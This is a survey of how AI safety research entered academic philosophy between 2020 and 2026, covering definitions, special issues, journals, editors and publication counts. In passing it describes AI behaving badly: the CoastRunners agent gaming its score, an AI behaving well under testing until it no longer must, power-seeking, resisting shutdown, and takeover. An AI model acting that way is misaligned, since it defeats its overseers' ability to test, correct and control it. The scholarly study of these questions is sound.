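# The growth of AI safety research in academic philosophy, 2020 to 2026

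## What is AI safety, and where did it stand in philosophy around 2020?

AI safety is research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It developed mostly outside philosophy departments, in computer science, a few research institutes and internet forums such as LessWrong. Between 2020 and 2026 it spread into academic philosophy, and journals, conferences, university centres and job advertisements began to feature it. Philosophers disagree about what counts as AI safety, and how large the spread looks depends on the definition used.

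Some philosophers working on AI safety ask whether almost any capable agent would have reason to gather power, whatever its ultimate goals. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, survey the research directions where philosophers have most to contribute. These include supervising systems more capable than their designers, making the inner workings of models understandable, and corrigibility, which is roughly an AI system's readiness to accept correction or shutdown.

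Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals or values that people intend. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides it into a technical problem, how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them, and a normative problem, which values to encode. As an example of the technical problem, an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly, scoring well but never finishing the race. The normative problem includes whether an AI assistant should do what its user says, what the user means, or what is good for the user. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, also include human control in the problem, and point out that most technical discussion imagines one person with one machine, although aligning AI with a whole society is harder.

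Digital ethics is the older, established philosophical study of computing, data and AI in society. It covers bias, privacy, transparency and responsibility. A digital ethicist might ask what makes it unfair for hiring software to rank one group of applicants lower because past employers did. Philosophy of AI is the widest term and covers all philosophical work about AI, much of which has nothing to do with harm. It includes John Searle's question of whether a machine that duplicates human behaviour thereby understands anything.

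### Harm in general, or catastrophe?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a very broad definition of AI safety in *What Is AI Safety?*, which appeared in *Philosophical Studies* the same year the journal devoted an issue to the subject. On what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. A study of biased lending software and a study of AI-assisted bioterrorism both qualify, as does a legal proposal or a piece of pure moral theory if it aims to reduce such harms.

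The Safety Conception covers a large part of digital ethics, but not all of it. It leaves out questions that are not about reducing harm, such as whether a company's algorithmic power over its users is legitimate, or what new forms of political representation AI might allow.

Many AI safety researchers would probably accept this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the field's practice departs from it in two ways.

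One is the habit of defining the field by catastrophic risk. They quote a 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, which describes members of the AI safety community as interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events, and they find the same emphasis in the Alignment Forum's description of its purpose. On this view, research on bias or privacy is marginal to AI safety or falls outside it.

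The other habit is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems such as aircraft, estimates how likely they are and recommends ways to reduce them. If this means only that both fields try to prevent harm, it adds nothing to the Safety Conception. It adds something only if work has to use engineering methods to count as AI safety. That would exclude most of what philosophers do on AI safety, including Nick Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence, Gabriel's work on alignment and Elliott Thornley's on AI agents and shutdown.

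They argue against both habits using conceptual engineering, a method in which philosophers ask which concept would be best to have rather than which one people now use. They apply two tests to a concept of AI safety. It should explain why the field's standard projects belong together, and adopting it should help reduce harm.

The catastrophic definition does badly on explanation because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and would be equally useful against small and large harms. For example, a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, because both were in its training text. The engineering definition fails because people don't use engineering to settle whether intelligent agents in general have reason to seek power. Any definition looser than the Safety Conception would include projects with no common purpose.

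For the practical test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects purely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. They argue that the first community will do best. They also suspect that defining safety in terms of catastrophe encourages gatekeeping, because two teams could run nearly the same experiment and only the team that described it in terms of future catastrophe would get credit for safety research. They conclude that AI companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders should support work that never mentions catastrophe.

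The obvious worry about a broad definition of AI safety is that extinction risk will get less attention once it shares a name with other harms. The paper replies that a community that ranks projects by merit will put catastrophe first if catastrophe deserves it, and suggests that it probably does not. This reply assumes too much. It is almost trivially true that people who rank projects perfectly by harm prevented will prevent more harm than people who work under an extra restriction. But a definition determines only which projects belong to a field, not how its members will rank them. Funders could adopt the broad definition and then follow fashion, or divide money according to the size of each faction. A narrow name might protect a neglected problem better. Which would happen is an empirical question, and the paper offers plausible considerations but no data.

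People outside philosophy had already argued about how broadly to define "AI safety". *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti 2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade. He wants separate names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making bank loans fair, because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute likewise asked people to name the particular harm they mean. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, answered that the term had always been broad and that others were now trying to narrow it.

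In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from safety science, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. Relative to that definition, injustice and extinction are both late additions. Fearnley and Habli call this widening "concept creep", a term from psychology for the gradual broadening of words for harm such as "bullying" and "trauma". They decline to say whether the widening of "safety" is good or bad overall, but they list a fuller approach to managing risk as a benefit and quarrels inside the field as a drawback. They quote John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's institute for ethics in AI, complaining that the declaration from the 2023 AI summit stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The Safety Conception is narrower because it covers only harm, but the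 meaning of "harm" can be stretched too.

### The same list, counted twice

All this matters for anyone who wants to measure the field. PhilArchive, an open archive where philosophers deposit their papers, returned 973 results in a search for "AI Risk". The top result concerns the risk categories in the European Union's AI Act. Further down come papers on medical diagnosis, disinformation and human resources, mixed in with arguments about extinction. Of the first 32 results, about half deal with extinction, global catastrophe or the loss of control over very powerful machines. Someone who defines AI safety by catastrophe would count those and stop. On Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition the AI Act papers come in as well, along with the ones on diagnosis and disinformation, and the total rises well above half. A paper that promises more efficient recruitment is out on either definition.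 (The archive ranks its results, so the proportion need not hold for all 973.)

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University uses another definition, built for computer science, and has trained software to pick out AI safety papers from a very large collection of research. The definition includes work on bias and explainability but ordinarily excludes normative arguments about the content of fairness or ethics. It would probably cover a paper on how to make a system follow utilitarian values, but probably not one arguing that AI developers should prefer utilitarianism to its rivals. Gabriel's article on alignment is a borderline case. Counts like ETO's can therefore show AI safety growing while missing much of what philosophers contribute.

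Outside philosophy, the narrow definition excludes most AI safety research. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* describes a review of published AI safety research in which only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction risk, and roughly two thirds proposed or tested concrete ways of reducing some harm. The choice of definition also affects when philosophers appear to have started working on AI safety. On the broad definition, they were doing so whenever they wrote about algorithmic bias, well before most of them had heard the term, and the growth after 2020 looks like a continuation of that work, whereas on the narrow definition they started from very little.

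### How philosophers publish and find work

Philosophers publish mainly in journals, and where a paper appears counts heavily when departments hire and promote. Generalist journals, such as *Philosophical Studies*, *Noûs* and *Mind*, take papers from most areas of philosophy. Specialist journals cover one area, as *Minds and Machines* does with AI and related topics. The most prestigious journals are mostly generalist, although a few specialist ones, such as *Ethics*, rank among them. When a generalist journal accepts a paper on a new topic, its editors give that topic space they could have given to epistemology or metaphysics. Acceptance by a specialist journal is weaker evidence of wide interest, because its readers already follow that area.

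Good journals reject most submissions. Many use double-anonymous review, in which author and referee do not learn each other's names, so that a famous author should have no advantage over a graduate student. Review is slow, and many philosophers would say that Gabriel's alignment article went through quickly. *Minds and Machines* received it on 22 February 2020, accepted it on 26 August and published it online on 1 October.

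A special issue, or topical collection, is a set of peer-reviewed papers on one theme. Guest editors propose the theme, publish a call for papers and manage the review. Special issues can get a new subject into a journal that might otherwise publish one paper on it every few years. They also make publication counts uneven, since a single proposal from two editors can lead to ten papers appearing together.

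Academic job advertisements usually name an area of specialisation (AOS), the field in which the new colleague must do research, and often an area of competence, which he or she must be able to teach. An advertisement with "ethics of AI" as its AOS is open to people who work on privacy as well as to people who work on extinction, so the AOS alone doesn't show whether a job is in AI safety. A postdoctoral post is a research job for a fixed term, commonly one to three years, and an outside grant often pays for it. A tenure-track post, in the American system, leads after about six years to a decision on permanent employment; British universities offer permanent lectureships with a probation period instead. A tenure-track appointment is stronger evidence that a department expects the subject to last, because the department commits to a salary, possibly for decades, while one donor can create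 several postdoctoral posts in a year.

### From the singularity to value alignment

In 2010 David Chalmers, already a leading philosopher of mind, published *The Singularity*, a long article on machine superintelligence. It built on an idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more intelligent successor. Chalmers (2010) turned this into an argument with numbered premises: there will be human-level AI; it will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human; and that will soon lead to AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Each premise assumes that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop, gets in the way. He numbered the premises so that opponents could see exactly which one they had to deny. Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level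 AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

He also wrote that philosophers had not found the singularity fascinating, though one might expect them to. People had discussed it in internet forums, popular books and workshops run by the independent Singularity Institute, and he guessed that academics had stayed away because it seemed speculative. He listed a few exceptions, including Bostrom. He had been interested in the subject since he was a student, but an invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit, which was not a philosophy conference, prompted him to work on it.

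The article appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, an interdisciplinary journal with a specialist theme. The journal then solicited commentaries, and in *The singularity*, Chalmers (2012) acknowledged 26 contributions. That is a big response, but because it was invited, it is better evidence of Chalmers's reputation and an editor's enthusiasm than of what philosophers were choosing to work on.

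Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford, where he ran the Future of Humanity Institute. Two of the ideas he defended in the book shaped later debate: that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, above all acquiring resources. The book had academic standing because Oxford University Press published it, but books do not go through double-anonymous review as journal articles do, and this one found readers far beyond philosophy. In the same year, the philosopher Vincent Müller edited a special issue of an AI journal, the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

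Danaher, a lecturer in law at Galway, soon gave Bostrom's reasoning a detailed philosophical critique. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, also published in a specialist journal, *Minds and Machines*, in 2015, compares that reasoning to a move in the philosophy of religion. Sceptical theists say that our failure to see why God would permit some terrible evil is no evidence that God has no reason, because a divine mind may see what we cannot. Bostrom warns that an AI's good behaviour in testing is poor evidence that it is safe, because a superintelligence might behave well until it no longer had to. Critics of sceptical theism reply that such doubt undermines ordinary beliefs too. Danaher thought the same might hold for AI, but left open whether this reduced the doomsayers' position to absurdity or gave people another reason to accept it.

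*Informatica*'s 2017 special issue, *Superintelligence*, was even further from the centre of philosophy. The journal describes itself at the start of the issue as serving mainly the European computer science, informatics and cognitive community, so few philosophers would have come across the papers in their ordinary reading. The papers were refereed, and the journal required at least two referees from outside the author's country. In *Editors' Introduction to the Special Issue on "Superintelligence"*, Carey, Maas and colleagues count four papers on strategic questions and three that propose directions for research.

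Gabriel's 2020 article differs from all of these because its questions come from ordinary moral and political philosophy. He argues against what he calls the simple thesis, that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values we like afterwards. He thinks the technical methods may limit which values can be loaded. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by maximising a numerical reward over time, which resembles utilitarianism, and it may be much harder to make such a system respect rights that no gain in the total can override. A machine also cannot simply learn ethics from human behaviour, since what people do does not settle what they ought to do. He concludes that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to identify the true morality. Political philosophers could work on that task without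 holding any view about superintelligence.

The author, however, was affiliated with DeepMind, an AI company in London, and the journal was again *Minds and Machines*. So the decade's best-known contributions came out in specialist journals, in a computer science journal and as a book, but none in a generalist philosophy journal. This list covers only a handful of prominent works and may miss other papers. Soon afterwards, the generalist journal *Ratio* published an article in which Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the standard case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two incompatible senses. PhilArchive lists the article under 2021.

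## How did philosophy journals come to devote special issues to AI safety?

In July 2025 *Philosophical Studies*, a generalist journal, devoted a whole issue to AI safety. Digitale Bibliotheek, a catalogue of the Dutch national library, lists 22 articles in the issue (volume 182, issue 7), which fill 584 pages, from 1495 to 2078.

The special issue began at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit founded by Dan Hendrycks, who trained in machine learning. The Center's staff write on its *About Us* page that the field's concepts are "still nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined" and that philosophers are good at clarifying concepts. In 2023 the Center hosted a dozen academic philosophers for a seven-month fellowship funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Hendrycks and one of the fellows, Rutgers assistant professor Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, became the guest editors.

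On 20 June 2023 the Center posted the call for papers, which had a deadline of 1 November, among the news of its *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*. The Center credits the fellows with creating the special issue and counts it as "field-building". It said openly that it wanted philosophers beyond its own dozen fellows to have reasons to work on AI safety.

Authors had a little over four months, which isn't long to write a philosophy paper from scratch, but at least four of the 22 papers existed in some form before the Center posted the call. Three fellows had already posted drafts: William D'Alessandro on 27 May, Simon Goldstein on 31 May and J. Dmitri Gallow on 14 June. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) had circulated as a working paper at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute the year before. Later, eight days before the deadline, another fellow, Elliott Thornley, posted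 a draft on the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable AI agent that neither resists nor seeks being switched off. The fellows may well have known the call was coming, but Thorstad almost certainly wrote his paper without it in mind. The issue let papers like his appear in a journal whose readers mostly work on other things.

The Center for AI Safety (2023) reported in its year-end newsletter that the issue had received over 30 papers. If that means between 31 and 39, and if all 22 published papers were among them, the editors accepted between 56 and 71 per cent. That looks lenient for a journal of this standing, though the comparison with ordinary issues is not quite fair, because authors who answer a themed call have already checked that their work fits, and the editors may have taken some papers later. Still, a paper on AI safety probably had a better chance here than as an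 ordinary submission.

The journal put accepted papers online one at a time. Thorstad's appeared in May 2024 and the opening paper on 24 June 2025. Counting AI safety papers by online date therefore spreads this issue across two years, while counting by printed issue puts its 22 papers in a single month.

### Who wrote the 22 papers

The Center had a dozen fellows, and its fellowship news reports work by ten philosophers who were evidently among them. Seven of the ten are first authors in the issue: D'Alessandro, Gallow, Goldstein, Thornley, Jacqueline Harding, Robert Long and Nathaniel Sharadin. An eighth, Kirk-Giannini, co-wrote the opening paper with Harding. At least seven of the 22 papers, just under a third, therefore have a fellow as first author, and the number could be slightly higher because the news doesn't cover two of the fellows.

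AI companies had a much smaller part. The one clear case is *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel 2025), which continues Gabriel's earlier work on alignment and argues that AI systems should follow principles that come from a fair process for weighing people's claims. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, and his co-author, Geoff Keeling, works at Google, according to PhilPeople's *Geoff Keeling* page.

Some authors came from university computer science. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists affiliations at MIT, Berkeley, University College London and Cambridge, and MIT files the paper under electrical engineering and computer science. At 51 pages, it is the longest in the issue. It criticizes what the four call the preferentist approach, which represents human values as preferences and treats alignment as satisfying them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose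 that AI systems should instead meet standards negotiated by everyone with a stake in them.

How many of the authors count as critics of AI safety depends on which claims a critic has to reject. Thorstad is a critic by almost any definition. He argues against the claim, familiar from Chalmers and Bostrom, that AI will rapidly improve itself far beyond us. He called the growth assumptions behind that claim "scientifically implausible" in the 2022 version of his paper and "undersupported" in the published abstract.

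Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?*, accept that AI might destroy us but doubt some of the remedies. Their argument assumes that every AI system eventually fails and that more powerful systems do more damage when they fail. A safety measure that delays failure then gives the system time to become more powerful, which makes the eventual disaster worse. They present the argument as conditional on its assumptions, and a reader who thinks failure is avoidable can reject the first one.

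Hendrycks, one of the guest editors, had argued in 2023 that natural selection would produce selfish AI systems. The issue included Maarten Boudry's paper on the limits of what natural selection can tell us about advanced AI. Gallow, although a fellow, was also something of a critic. His paper is about instrumental convergence, Bostrom's claim about shared intermediate goals. He circulated the draft as *Instrumental Convergence?* and published it as *Instrumental divergence*.

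Five of the 22 papers are by people who dispute a prominent claim or method, counting Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who oppose what they describe as the dominant practice in alignment. Only Thorstad, Boudry and Gallow deal with the standard reasons for expecting catastrophe. There may well be no contributor who thinks the whole subject is a mistake.

### Other journals, other themes

*Philosophies*, an open-access journal from the publisher MDPI, had called for papers on AI safety about two years earlier. Yampolskiy's call, *The Perils of Artificial Intelligence*, set a deadline of 1 December 2021 and invited work on everything from bias to the control of superintelligence. He expected papers from "leading AI Safety researchers". The issue would give people already in the field a philosophy journal to publish in, whereas Hendrycks and Kirk-Giannini were trying to draw philosophers into the field.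 *Philosophies* also charged 1,400 Swiss francs for each published paper, which gave MDPI a financial reason to run many special issues. Its willingness to run this one is therefore weak evidence that philosophers had become interested in AI safety.

In 2023, three generalist philosophy journals set deadlines for four special issues on AI within six months. The first deadline, on 1 May, was for *Inquiry*, whose editors invited papers on any topic where philosophy and AI meet. They said that powerful deep-learning systems had made these questions salient. *American Philosophical Quarterly* followed with two issues. Luciano Floridi, a leading figure in digital ethics, edited one on the ethics of AI. Selmer Bringsjord, a cognitive scientist, edited the other, on whether AI systems can be genuine moral agents, and began his call by mentioning ChatGPT. The editors seem to have been responding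 to the same new systems, but only the *Philosophical Studies* issue, which had the last deadline, was about safety.

Floridi's list of topics included discrimination, deepfakes, cyberconflict and human autonomy, but not alignment or extinction. He added that "purely historical or speculative articles are not encouraged", which would have put off many people who write about superintelligence. His issue was largely open to AI safety on the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, since deepfakes and discrimination are harms, but it had almost no room for AI safety on a definition that covers only catastrophic risks.

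*Philosophical Studies* has taken on at least three more AI collections. *Normative Theory and Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Seth Lazar of the Australian National University with Claire Benn, Todd Karhu and Pamela Robinson, has ten articles. The earliest listed, Linda Eggert's *Autonomised harming*, came out in July 2023. The collection's editors wanted to know how thinking about AI might change moral theory. That could include work on safety, and Robinson counts AI safety among her subjects, but the collection was not organized around reducing harm.

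The special issue "Superintelligent Robots" is less about AI safety than its title suggests. The call, which 4TU.Ethics circulated as *Special Issue Superintelligent Robots*, groups its topics under six headings. Two of them, one on control and alignment and the other on societal and existential risks, are plainly about safety. The others include rights for robots and whether robots could be persons. In May 2025, Gordon (2025), one of the issue's two guest editors, extended the deadline by several months. Such extensions are routine, but this one gives little reason to think the editors had more good papers than they could publish. The third collection, on chatbot companions, covers what these companions are and whether relationships with them raise special moral problems.

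*Synthese*, a journal known for epistemology and philosophy of science, has two collections on AI. ISPR's notice for the first, headed *Epistemic Agency in the Age of AI*, lists seven topics, including scientific understanding and responsibility for belief, but none is about safety. Farina (2025) advertised the second in *The Philosophy of Generative AI*, a notice sent to philosophers' mailing lists. That collection is meant to bring together perspectives from East and West.

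Among the later calls, the one from the interdisciplinary journal *AI and Ethics* gave safety the most room. Dias (2026), in *CFP*, announced a collection on AI agents, systems that choose and carry out actions with some independence. The six guest editors, one of them at Google Research, put "safety" in the collection's title and listed ten areas, including alignment, drifting goals, collusion between agents and self-replication, as well as emotional attachment and legal liability. They invited contributions from "philosophy, AI safety, engineering, law" and other fields, treating AI safety as a field alongside philosophy.

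The table compares these collections. For most of them, the last column describes what the editors asked for in the call for papers, which may differ from what they received.

| Collection and journal | Guest editors | Deadline | Place of AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Perils of Artificial Intelligence, *Philosophies* | Yampolskiy | 1 December 2021 | The whole theme |
| Normative Theory and Artificial Intelligence, *Philosophical Studies* | Lazar, Benn, Karhu, Robinson | By invitation | Possible, not the theme; 10 papers |
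| The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, *American Philosophical Quarterly* | Floridi | 31 July 2023 | Present harms |
| Can AIs Be Bona Fide Moral Agents?, *American Philosophical Quarterly* | Bringsjord | 15 August 2023 | Not a listed topic |
| AI safety, *Philosophical Studies* | Kirk-Giannini, Hendrycks | 1 November 2023 | The whole theme; 22 papers |
| Superintelligent Robots, *Philosophical Studies* | Gordon, Gunkel | 31 October 2025 | Two of six headings |
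| Epistemic Agency in the Age of AI, *Synthese* | Buijsman, Pantsar, Pozzi | 1 February 2026 | None of seven topics |
| AI Agents, *AI and Ethics* | Johnson and five others | 31 May 2026 | Part of the theme |
| The Philosophy of Generative AI, *Synthese* | Farina, Liu | 1 June 2026 | Not in the title |
| Generative AI Companions, *Philosophical Studies* | Ganapini, Thanagopal, Clowes | 1 June 2026 | Harms to users, at most |

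The newest calls will take a while to produce issues. ISPR's *Generative AI Companions* gives October 2026 for first decisions on the companions collection, April 2027 for final decisions and September 2027 for the start of online publication. If the editors of the other two collections that closed in May and June 2026 work at a similar pace, they won't have complete issues before 2027 either.

The vocabulary of AI safety has spread beyond the field. In *AI, Animals, and the Future*, Faria (2025) invited papers for the *Journal of Ethics* on "aligning AI trajectories with nonhuman welfare". The worry is that AI will worsen conditions for animals on farms and in laboratories. Torres, a historian of ideas about human extinction, called for an issue of another journal to criticise people in Silicon Valley who would welcome humanity's replacement.

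A new journal gave existential risk more coverage than most of these collections did. Löhr (2025), in *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of "Philosophy of AI"*, says that he and Vincent Müller founded *Philosophy of AI* because no existing journal covered exactly that subject. Its first volume opens with an article by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne on the ways humanity might survive AI. Four commentaries follow, with a reply from Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. Seven of the volume's eleven papers are about existential risk, but six of them belong to this one exchange. The seventh, by Andrea Sauchelli, is about what would count as human survival.

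### What guest editors do, and the worry about them

Special issues can make it easier to find referees. A good referee for a paper on whether an AI agent would let people switch it off, for example, would know both decision theory and the computer science on this problem, and in 2023 few philosophers did. A regular editor who can't find such a referee may send the paper to a decision theorist who thinks the topic is science fiction, or wait months while people decline. Guest editors know who works on the subject and can ask colleagues for favours. Many of those colleagues will have submitted papers themselves, so they have a reason to help.

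A call for papers also gives philosophers a deadline, which they otherwise rarely have, and a journal that will want the paper by then. Papers in special issues may also attract more readers. In a call for one such issue, Topoi told authors that these papers often attract more citations than regular ones, although the journal was recruiting contributors and had an interest in saying so.

The journal keeps some control over who becomes a guest editor. Under AI & Society's *Guidelines for Special Issue Proposals*, prospective guest editors submit their CVs, a draft call, a timetable and an estimate of the number of submissions. The editor-in-chief may work with them on a promising proposal before deciding whether to accept it. The guest editors then have a good deal of influence, because they write the call, decide where to advertise it, usually suggest the referees and can invite people they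 already admire. Lazar and his colleagues took papers by invitation only. For the companions issue, the editors named three invited contributors in the call.

Double-anonymous review only partly limits this influence, because editors can still know who the authors are. Bringsjord asked authors to email him their anonymised papers, with their names and affiliations in the message. *Philosophical Studies* is stricter. In the calls for its other AI collections, it requires authors to submit through its own system rather than by email, and promises its standard double-anonymous review. Presumably the same rules applied to its AI safety issue.

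The worry about that issue is that a small network may have picked its own papers, which would make publication in a respected journal weaker evidence of their quality for outsiders than it usually is. One guest editor directed the organisation that ran the fellowship, the other had been a fellow, and fellows were first authors of about a third of the papers. Several fellows had posted drafts under their own names, and the Center had announced them on its website. The editors almost certainly recognised these papers, and a referee from the same circle might have too. One of the editors and a fellow wrote the opening paper, which proposes a definition of AI safety.

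Defenders of the issue can argue that in 2023 nearly everyone competent to edit it was in or near that network, and that outside editors would have made worse decisions. They can also point to the 15 papers whose first authors do not appear in the fellowship's news, and to the open call, which let people the editors didn't know submit papers, as an invitation-only collection would not. The editors published work by Thorstad, and by Boudry on natural selection. It is also not unusual for guest editors to contribute. Mitchell Green, for example, has a paper in the collection on language and AI that he is helping to edit for *Philosophy of AI*.

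Publishing critics is good evidence that the editors did not keep out dissent, but weaker evidence that they kept standards high. Editors who want a field to grow have a reason to accept a merely decent paper, whichever side its author takes. Comparing the acceptance rates for fellows and for everyone else would help to show whether the editors favoured their friends, but not whether the bar was low for all. Testing that would require looking at what *Philosophical Studies* and similar journals accept in their ordinary issues, where a paper on AI safety competes with papers on knowledge and free will and no guest editor is hoping to fill a volume.

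## How much AI safety work do philosophy journals publish?

Generalist philosophy journals publish AI safety papers in their ordinary issues, but they seem to publish few. The table gives a sample of ten. It covers papers about alignment, loss of control or catastrophe, and papers that connect their subject to AI safety by name. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition would also include work on medical software, online persuasion and much else.

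The earliest of the ten is Müller and Cannon's 2021 article in *Ratio*. In 2023, Nathaniel Sharadin published *Predicting and Preferring* in *Inquiry*. He considers whether doctors should use machine learning to predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would have wanted, and according to the abstract on PhilArchive, he discusses AI safety only in his conclusion. *Inquiry* was collecting papers for its special issue on AI that year, so his paper may not have been an ordinary submission.

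In 2024 Leonard Dung published a nine-page paper, *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, in *Analysis*, which specialises in short papers. People who fear that AI will cause human extinction assume that a superintelligent AI could have terrible goals. Dung examines the view that it couldn't, perhaps because the ability to reason about morality comes with intelligence. His *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, published the same year in the specialist journal *AI & Society*, makes the much larger claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

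Adam Bales also chose a limited question for *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, in the *Philosophical Quarterly* (2025). He asks what it would mean for humanity to lose power to AI, and what would have to be true for powerful AI to bring that about. He sets aside how likely a takeover is, granting that this depends on empirical matters that philosophers are often badly placed to judge. A referee can assess his answer without knowing machine learning, which probably helps a paper like this through ordinary review. Bales also had experience writing for the journal, since his PhilPeople page lists a 2018 paper there on decision theory. Earlier in 2025 the same journal published Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency*, a borderline case because what makes an AI system an agent matters to safety but is also a question in the philosophy of action.

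*Philosophical Studies* put two more papers online in July 2025. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue against the claim that a rational AI would try to preserve its goals. The usual reasoning is that an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps that goal. They reply that means-end rationality requires an agent only to take the means to the goals it has, so an agent that has dropped a goal doesn't violate this requirement by no longer pursuing it.

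The other paper, by Jakob Stenseke, gives two reasons for not talking about how to control a superhuman AI. The AI could use our plans against us, and it might infer from them that we are a threat. Pattison (2025), in *July Edition*, an issue of the Philosophy of Computing newsletter, notes that Stenseke does not fully endorse silence. (Publishing the paper would have been an odd way to practise it.)

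Both papers went online after the opening paper of the journal's AI safety issue and are probably not part of that issue. They could belong to the collection on superintelligent robots, whose call for papers was open at the time. If they do, *Philosophical Studies* drops out of the sample.

*Analytic Philosophy* has accepted a paper by Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad, listed in PhilArchive's *Results for 'AI safety'*. They argue that if we create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard both to keep them from threatening us and to avoid mistreating them. The sample also includes two articles from *Philosophy Compass*, which publishes surveys of current work. In 2024, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini reviewed two arguments for catastrophic risk, and in 2025, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini surveyed approaches to safety. These surveys are evidence that editors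 think a literature exists, but they add little new research to it.

| Year | Journal | Paper | Connection with AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | *Ratio* | Müller and Cannon | Criticises the argument for existential risk |
| 2023 | *Inquiry* | Sharadin, *Predicting and Preferring* | In the conclusion |
| 2024 | *Analysis* | Dung, *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* | A premise of the argument for existential risk |
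| 2024 | *Philosophy Compass* | Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini | Survey of arguments for catastrophic risk |
| 2025 | *Philosophy Compass* | D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini | Survey of approaches to safety |
| 2025 | *Philosophical Quarterly* | Dung, *Understanding Artificial Agency* | Borderline |
| 2025 | *Philosophical Quarterly* | Bales, *AI takeover and human disempowerment* | Loss of control |
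| 2025 | *Philosophical Studies* | Southan, Ward and Semler | Whether AI would preserve its goals |
| 2025 | *Philosophical Studies* | Stenseke | Whether to discuss control in public |
| Forthcoming | *Analytic Philosophy* | Bradley and Saad | Alignment and the treatment of AI |

Excluding the surveys, the sample has one paper each from 2021, 2023 and 2024, four from 2025 and one forthcoming. This apparent growth could be a result of the order in which PhilArchive lists papers. Its AI safety category lists manuscripts first, then forthcoming work, then published work from newest to oldest. The first 50 entries reach back only to 2024, so a paper from 2022 would be easy to miss.

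None of those 50 entries is a paper in *Noûs*, *Mind*, *Ethics* or the *Journal of Philosophy*. The entries include all 26 forthcoming works in the category, so it contained no forthcoming papers from these four journals when PhilArchive produced the list, apparently in early 2025. That is weak evidence about what the journals publish, since authors don't always deposit their papers, and it doesn't cover papers from before 2024 or after the list was made. *Philosophical Studies* had seven papers among the 50, but at least five of them appeared in its special issue.

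The sample offers some evidence against the worry that a small network was publishing its own work. Of the people who wrote the eight research papers, only Sharadin seems to have held a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. If the others' papers all appeared in ordinary issues, they were accepted without sympathetic guest editors.

Philosophy journals still publish little AI safety work relative to their total output. Michael Prinzing examined 38,442 articles published in 21 highly regarded philosophy journals between 1970 and 2024, an average of about 700 a year, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophy* (2026). The sample's four research papers from 2025 would be 0.6 per cent of a year's output. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be under 6 per cent. This is only a rough comparison, because Prinzing's 21 journals may not be the ones in the table.

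### A journal for philosophy of AI alone

Löhr and Müller founded *Philosophy of AI* to fill a gap among the specialist journals. *Minds and Machines*, *Philosophy & Technology*, *AI & Society* and *AI and Ethics* all publish philosophy of AI, but Löhr says that each also publishes much that is either not about AI or not philosophy. *Philosophy of AI* belongs to the Society for the Philosophy of AI, and both date from a conference in Erlangen in December 2023. The journal accepts broadly analytic work on AI from any area of philosophy and uses double-anonymous review.

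Löhr writes that philosophy of AI is "no longer a niche topic" and mentions new professorships, research groups, centres and degree programmes. He gives no figures, and as the founder of a journal, he has an incentive to see demand for it.

The journal is free to read and to publish in, a model Löhr calls diamond open access. The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation contributes funding, and a team in Cologne provides technical support. Unlike *Philosophies*, the journal earns nothing by accepting a paper, which removes one reason for accepting weak ones, although any new journal still needs enough papers to fill its volumes.

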